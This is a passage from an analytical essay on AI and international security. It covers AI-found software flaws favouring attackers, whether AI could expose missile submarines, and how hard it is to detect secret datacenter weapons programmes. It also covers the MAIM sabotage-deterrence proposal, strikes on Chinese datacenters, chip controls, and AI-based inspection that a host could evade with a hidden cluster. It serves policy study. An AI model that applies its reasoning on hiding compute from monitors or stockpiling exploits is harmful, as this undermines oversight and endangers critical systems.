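After three months, it is only 8 percent. With three flaws in reserve for each system, the chance becomes

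(1 − (1 − e^(−t))³)^10

which is about 90 percent after three months. A datacenter could therefore be very useful for keeping an arsenal of flaws stocked, even if it found nothing that human hackers could not.

This assumes that defenders discover each flaw independently. If they run a similar model on the same code, they will tend to find the attacker's reserve flaws too, and the attacker could lose all three in the same week.

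Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, and so far they have been slow. In its *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026, Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had reported 530 to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. These were early figures, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Garrity (2026), who has tracked the project for the security company VulnCheck, notes that Anthropic did not update its public list of flaws between late May and around the start of September, which made progress hard to follow from outside.

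Users must then install each fix, and until they do, the published fix can show attackers where to look. AI therefore probably favours attackers for a while, even if it eventually makes software much safer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

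Hacking is also a poor substitute for a nuclear arsenal as a deterrent. A country can test a missile in public and still have others like it, but if it proves that it can break into a rival's power grid, the rival will look for the flaw. A cyberattack that shut down most of a country's networks might also leave its nuclear missiles ready to fire, and an attacker who wanted to remove that danger would have to find the country's missile submarines.

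### A century of progress in ten years

Ballistic missile submarines can stay hidden underwater for months. If an enemy destroyed a country's cities and air bases in a surprise attack, that country's submarines could still retaliate, so the attack would be suicidal. Nuclear strategists call this ability to retaliate a secure second strike. Britain relies entirely on submarines for it, while the United States, Russia and China also have nuclear missiles on land.

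Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos proposal for an AI Factory. If progress is k times faster, then in year t it reaches the level that people would otherwise have expected in year

Y = 2030 + k(t − 2030)

With k = 10, technology in 2040 would be at the level the old rate of progress would have reached in 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles for decades. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last one first deploys, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected when it is due to retire. That implies retirement in about 2080, and by the same formula, sensing would reach the level once expected for 2080 in 2035. The navy could add better coatings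 or decoys by then, but it could not design and build a new fleet.

A country that thought its submarines would soon be detectable might put its remaining missiles on higher alert, or fire them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Its rival might be tempted to strike while the advantage lasted.

Pruet and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not a forecast. Tenfold is also a demanding assumption. The speed-up formula used for the Manhattan Project limits even an infinitely fast AI to a gain of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI can speed up, so a tenfold gain requires f to be at least 0.9.

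| Share that is thinking (f) | Greatest possible speed-up | Progress from 2030 to 2040, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

Thinking would therefore have to take up at least nine-tenths of the time spent on undersea research, unless AI also made experiments faster. Such a large share seems unlikely because researchers in this field have to take measurements at sea.

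### What a datacenter cannot supply

Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI might make submarines easier to detect. It might help discover a material that superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, at higher temperatures than existing ones. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to magnetic fields, and a submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's field. A material that needed less cooling would make such sensors practical at sea. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, AI had shown promise in searching for these materials but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

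Even with a perfect material, most of the work would remain. Somebody would have to make it, build the sensors, fit them to aircraft or underwater drones, and test them against real submarines. A compact object's magnetic disturbance also weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would detect a submarine only about ten times as far away, provided natural magnetic noise did not hide it.

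Sound travels far in water, so navies find submarines mostly by listening. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, examines how warming affects submarine hunting by changing the way sound travels underwater. A model trained on old recordings could become less accurate, and only new measurements would show by how much. Recordings of a rival's newest submarines are also scarce, because those boats are built to be quiet.

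*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a detailed study of whether missile submarines can survive, explains why better software cannot simply make up for weak signals. A listening system decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times, it will raise 240 false alarms a day. Less sensitive software raises fewer false alarms but misses more submarines. Longer rows of underwater microphones help with both problems but need larger vehicles to carry them. Each remaining alarm needs further checking, perhaps by a ship or aircraft, whereas a hacking model can easily check its own results.

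A navy planning a disarming strike would also have to find every submarine at once. If ten are at sea and it has a 90 percent chance of locating each, its chance of locating all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of locating all ten, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of locating each. It would then have to follow them until it attacked.

Covering enough ocean for this would take a huge number of machines. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most underwater drones can't stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where an enemy could sabotage them. China is nevertheless trying to build such a system. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer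 sensor network, from the seabed to space, that China plans to extend across several seas.

### Whether the oceans will become transparent

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, gave the most prominent warning, concluding that hiding missile submarines might be impossible by the 2050s. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. In that account, AI would combine signals from many ships, aircraft and drone vessels, so the forecast depends on navies having deployed them.

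Stefanick thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so he expects China and Russia to use them to protect their own submarines before anyone can use them to hunt a rival's. Submarines are also so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in 2009. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise see technology helping both hunter and hunted, by improving tracking as well as deception and warning.

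In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to listening data would improve submarine detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the naval expert Sidharth Kaushal is more optimistic about this use of AI, arguing that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors and struggle mainly to sort through the data.

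*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the strongest argument that a large lead in AI would overturn these judgements. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, as well as underwater drones to follow them, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

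Pimpale's own evidence suggests that costs would fall by less than a factor of ten. At two rocket companies, he finds that production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of the production spending is office work, and that some parts are expensive mainly because the cost of researching and testing them is spread over few units. That may be true, but he does not show that the savings would be so large. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably find submarines that move slowly at great depth.

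These forecasts conflict less than they seem. Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in about 2045, before the period that most worried the Australian researchers. He and Sanchez also consider known technologies, and Stefanick expects both sides to improve at a similar pace. Neither assumption would hold if one country made a century of progress in a decade. Winter-Levy, who is also sceptical, accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate.

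For the next ten years or so, the sceptics have the better case, because even Pimpale's scenario requires satellites and drones that nobody has built. But he is right that governments that merely feared their submarines were becoming visible might build more weapons and give themselves less time to decide whether to fire, long before anyone had a working system.

### From a discovery to a usable capability

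| | Hacking | Finding submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the discovery | On a copy of the target's software | At sea, against submarines that try to hide |
| Producing it in quantity | Copy a file | Build sensors, drones, ships or satellites |
| The other side's answer | Fix the flaw and install the update | Quieter submarines, decoys and jamming |
| Likely life of the advantage | Days to months, unless new flaws replace the old | Possibly years |

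Software moves from discovery to use very quickly, but defenders can replace it quickly too. A new way of finding submarines would take far longer to deploy, and the country whose submarines were exposed might need just as long to hide them again. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters.

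Military organisations also add delay. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the forces absorb it. This applies to both advances, because a network's owner has to approve and install a software update, and a submarine commander has to trust a new detector before acting on it.

The gap would be shortest for a country that already had the equipment. If AI found a better way to interpret underwater sound, the United States or China might apply it to existing sensors within months and test it on the next submarine that passed. A company with a larger datacenter but no navy could make the same discovery but would still need a government's sensors to use it.

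## Whether other countries could detect and stop such a programme

In their OpenAI paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will enable "significant scientific discovery in a datacenter with minimal observability". They think an advance made inside a small datacenter may be "essentially impossible" to see from outside. They are probably right about the research itself. Other governments would have a better chance of detecting the programme once it began to build or test something, but a cyberweapon may never need a visible test.

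Governments could keep scientific discoveries secret long before AI. Pruet and colleagues point out that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography years before anyone published it. GCHQ did the work in the early 1970s and admitted it only in 1997. The work took a few mathematicians and no unusual equipment, so satellites could not have detected it. Academic researchers still found the same methods within a few years, and Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such rediscovery easier.

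Most military research has needed far more people and money than a programme inside a single datacenter would. Pruet and colleagues argue that the scale of this research gave rivals some idea of what was coming, which helped to keep relations stable. If AI agents replace most of the people, rivals lose much of that warning.

### Signs of a nuclear programme and of a computing project

*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces. Advanced AI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of ordinary sites already have.

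| Sign | Nuclear weapons programme | AI research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Enrichment plants or reactors, which have few other uses | A datacenter like many others |
| Power and cooling | Varies with the type of plant | Over a gigawatt for the largest site, but less than a supermarket for the smallest useful cluster |
| Purchases | Specialised equipment that governments track | AI chips, which companies buy in enormous numbers |
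| Staff | Thousands of builders, engineers and operators | Perhaps a few dozen scientists, plus ordinary technicians |
| Network traffic | Reveals little | Shows how busy a site is, but encryption hides the content |
| Physical traces | Radioactive material | Heat and electrical noise |

Spies could learn more than satellite images would show. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes national spying organisations with 1,000 or more staff that might recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a site's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. Such clues might reveal how a model is built but probably not whether it is working on a vaccine or a weapon, which spies could learn from a well-placed employee.

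A datacenter programme would have far fewer employees to recruit. If each of n people who know the secret has an independent chance q of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, a staff of 2,000, about the size of wartime Los Alamos, has an 86 percent chance of at least one leak that year. For a staff of 60, the chance is 6 percent. But an informer in the smaller group would probably know much more, especially if the AI agents kept a shared record of everything they had tried.

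Experts going quiet can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) puts the number of elite AI engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, so rivals might notice if several dozen went quiet. But a government that ran a finished model would need few of these specialists. It would mainly need weapons scientists, and those who already work in secret would not have to change their habits.

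### What satellites can and cannot establish

Satellite images can show where a datacenter is, how fast it is expanding, and how much cooling and electrical equipment it has. Analysts can use these details to estimate its IT power and roughly how many chips it holds. Epoch AI based its figures for Colossus 2 partly on such images.

Overhead images cannot show what a datacenter's computers are working on. A hall where AI agents are designing a weapon looks the same from above as one where they are writing software for a bank. Heat may show that the computers are running, but it would do so in either case.

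The estimates are also too rough to reveal a small project inside a large site. In November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts. The 100,000 agents that Los Alamos researchers imagined would need about 50 megawatts, or about a sixth of that revision, even if each chip ran only four agents.

Suppose an intelligence agency is watching 1,000 large datacenters, one of which hosts secret weapons research. It has a test that identifies the weapons site 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would produce about 50 false alarms, and each flagged site would have less than a 2 percent chance of being the weapons site. The agency would need an informer or intercepted messages to narrow the list.

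### Large sites and small clusters

A very large datacenter is easy to find. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes datacenters as "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". But large sites are now so common that finding one is little evidence of a weapons programme. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts worldwide datacenter spending this year at almost $1 trillion, including about $670 billion by America's biggest technology companies.

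A cluster for 3,000 agents would cost at most about $60 million by the earlier estimate, or one part in 17,000 of that spending. It could do less than Colossus 2, and could not train a leading model or make the millions of attempts at a hard problem that a search for new code-breaking methods might require. It could still greatly help a weapons laboratory, and falling inference costs would let it do more each year.

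A programme would not need its own building, because it could rent part of a commercial site or use a publicly known government supercomputer. Los Alamos announced that it was running o3 on its Venado supercomputer, but outsiders cannot see what its scientists ask the model to do. Knowing who controls the computers and what else those people are building is therefore more useful than knowing how large the computers are.

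### When a hidden programme would become visible

A nuclear programme would still have to produce fissile material, and that remains the best opportunity to detect it. Detection is not certain, since inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. A full nuclear test is much harder to hide, and the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's. But a country could have a simple bomb without testing it, so other countries might act too late if they waited for a test.

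Biological weapons programmes are easier to disguise, because their laboratories and factories resemble those that make medicines. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its programme for years, even though it had dozens of sites and a large staff. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the programme's extent only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A programme that used AI in place of some of its staff would have fewer potential defectors, and its laboratories would look no more suspicious.

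A rival would notice a new way to find submarines when a navy began to build and deploy the sensors. The rival might not know how well they worked, but it would probably have years to respond. A cyberweapon gives no such warning, because its makers can test it on copies of the target's software in the datacenter where they developed it. The victim might first learn of it during an attack, unless its own agents had already found the flaw that the weapon exploits.

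Detection therefore works best against nuclear weapons, where a datacenter helps least, and worst against cyberattacks, where it helps most.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that found a dangerous programme would have to decide whether to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of interference already deters states from seeking dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

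"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that if one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether that state keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have a strong reason to disable the project first. On this argument, a state that expects sabotage will not make the attempt, or will at least let others see that its project is harmless.

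The proposal arranges the possible responses in order of severity:

1. Spying on the developers and their facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

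Pruet and colleagues help to explain when a state that has fallen behind would act. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive suddenly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking first becomes more attractive. In a simple version of this argument, the state attacks when

s × p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival's project will give it a decisive advantage, L is the loss this would cause, s is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. Suppose L is 100. A cyberattack with a C of 2 and a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile if p is above 4 percent. A missile strike with a C of 40 and a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if p is above 44 percent. If the rival's lead would be modest and L is only 5, the missile strike is not worthwhile at any value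 of p.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why observability matters so much to MAIM. A government that cannot see inside a datacenter has to guess p. It will ignore a real threat if it guesses too low, and it may attack a datacenter that only runs a company's customer service if it guesses too high.

### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that a state could protect its datacenter by burying it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site would be difficult, expanding it later would be harder still, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This answer is convincing for the world's largest supercomputer but does not apply to a cluster that draws 1.6 megawatts.

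Rivals might also attack datacenters that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would let rivals distinguish ordinary services from dangerous projects. MAIM would then depend on inspection agreements, the kind of agreement it is supposed to make less necessary. They criticise treaties to pause AI development because nobody could verify them, but choosing which datacenter to sabotage requires much of the same information as verifying a treaty.

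To reduce the danger of escalation, the paper recommends that states make the order of responses clear in advance, improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and build datacenters far from cities. Clear rules would help with deliberate escalation, but they would help less if a state blamed a rival for an ordinary equipment failure. Such a mistake is a real possibility because, according to the paper, training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage.

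Others think governments should prepare to live with a rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) set out one such approach for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. According to an unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a RAND report rejects preventive attacks on AI sites because they could set off catastrophic escalation, and it puts more weight on resilience.

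The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop a winner-takes-all race, since each side may fear defeat more than war. MAIM partly answers this objection, because rivals threaten to make the project fail as well as to punish its owner. If sabotage reliably works, a state gains nothing by risking it.

Other countries probably could not reliably detect and stop a weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with projects to build superintelligence, which need huge training runs and large staffs. They think such projects could not keep out a superpower's spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. A weapons programme, however, could start with a finished model and a few dozen people who already have security clearances. AI Frontiers notes that copying a model's weights is trivial for anyone with full access to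 them, so the owner could keep spare copies elsewhere. An attack on the datacenter could destroy the chips and delay the programme, but the backup copies of the model and any designs would survive.

### The proposal to prepare for strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 27 August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew wide attention in September because it discussed military strikes on Chinese datacenters. Its author, Jacob Stokes, previously worked on national security in the Obama administration.

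The report's formal recommendation is milder than the headlines. It calls for an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends tracking the resources going into AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report's suggestion that a state that had fallen behind could try sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also considers bombing but warns that it would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

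WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Insane proposal", 2026), a German news article, reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless because they risked a direct war between two nuclear powers. It also reports that Chinese state media compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

Datacenters are vulnerable to physical attack. Brookings describes Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 that damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused further damage from water. But Iran was attacking sites in small countries without nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* notes that American and Chinese datacenters are mostly on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

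Timing would be an even harder problem. WinFuture reports that Stokes wants American intelligence agencies to define the signs of a Chinese breakthrough, but according to his own report, AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable". A strike before the breakthrough would rest on a guess about what a datacenter might do, while a later strike might come too late because China could already have copied the model to other sites. An exercise that exposed this problem would be useful, and might well persuade officials that bombing is a poor option.

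### Export controls, laws and inspections

Other checks carry less risk of war, but most of them bind companies more than governments.

| Check | Whom it mainly binds | Effect on a state running its own programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sellers and foreign buyers | Can limit a state that cannot make good chips, but not its use of chips it already has |
| Disclosure laws | Large AI developers | Very little |
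| Company bans on weapons work | Customers | None if the company makes an exception or the state runs an open-weight model |
| Weapons treaties | States that have joined | Binding in law, but inspectors do not examine computers |
| Inspection of computing | States that agree to it | Potentially strong, but no such system exists |

Export controls would work best against a very large programme in a country that depends on imported chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to hold licences that record each chip's owner and location, with inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Chips could also report their position by timing signals to known landmarks. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond error in the round-trip time shifts the estimated distance by about 100 kilometres. This is accurate enough to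 show which country a chip is in, but it wouldn't show what the chip is doing.

These were proposals in 2025, and the US government had not settled the broader policy by September 2026, when CNAS (2026) listed how, or whether, to restrict China's access to the best chips as an open question. Even strict controls could easily miss a small cluster. The 750 chips that 3,000 agents might need are about one in every 800 of the chips at a site the size of Colossus 2.

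California's disclosure law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It could expose a company's secret weapons project. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a state law does not bind a foreign ministry of defence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models to develop weapons. Such bans can work when the company runs the model, as Anthropic showed when it identified the armed cell in Yemen. They do not stop a government that has the company's cooperation. OpenAI, for example, supplied o3 to a nuclear weapons laboratory. If a state runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no company monitors its use.

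Treaties already forbid some of the weapons a datacenter might help to design. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build bombs, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Neither treaty gives anyone the right to see what a country's AI agents are doing.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do this inspecting. A system inside the datacenter would examine the code and commands and report only whether the site was following the rules, so the two sides could check compliance without exposing commercial or military secrets. They call the idea speculative, and they intend it for checking whether a site is creating dangerous new models. Detecting weapons research done with a finished model would require a more intrusive check, because the inspector would have to read the agents' work and judge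 its purpose. At 35 tokens a second each, 3,000 agents would write about nine billion tokens a day. Another AI could read that much, but a dishonest host could run the forbidden work on a second cluster that the inspector never saw.

According to CNAS, the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Those talks might eventually lead to inspections of commercial datacenters. Inspections of weapons laboratories seem much less likely, because Los Alamos would have to let an inspector approved by China read the work on its Venado supercomputer, and a Chinese laboratory would have to accept the equivalent.
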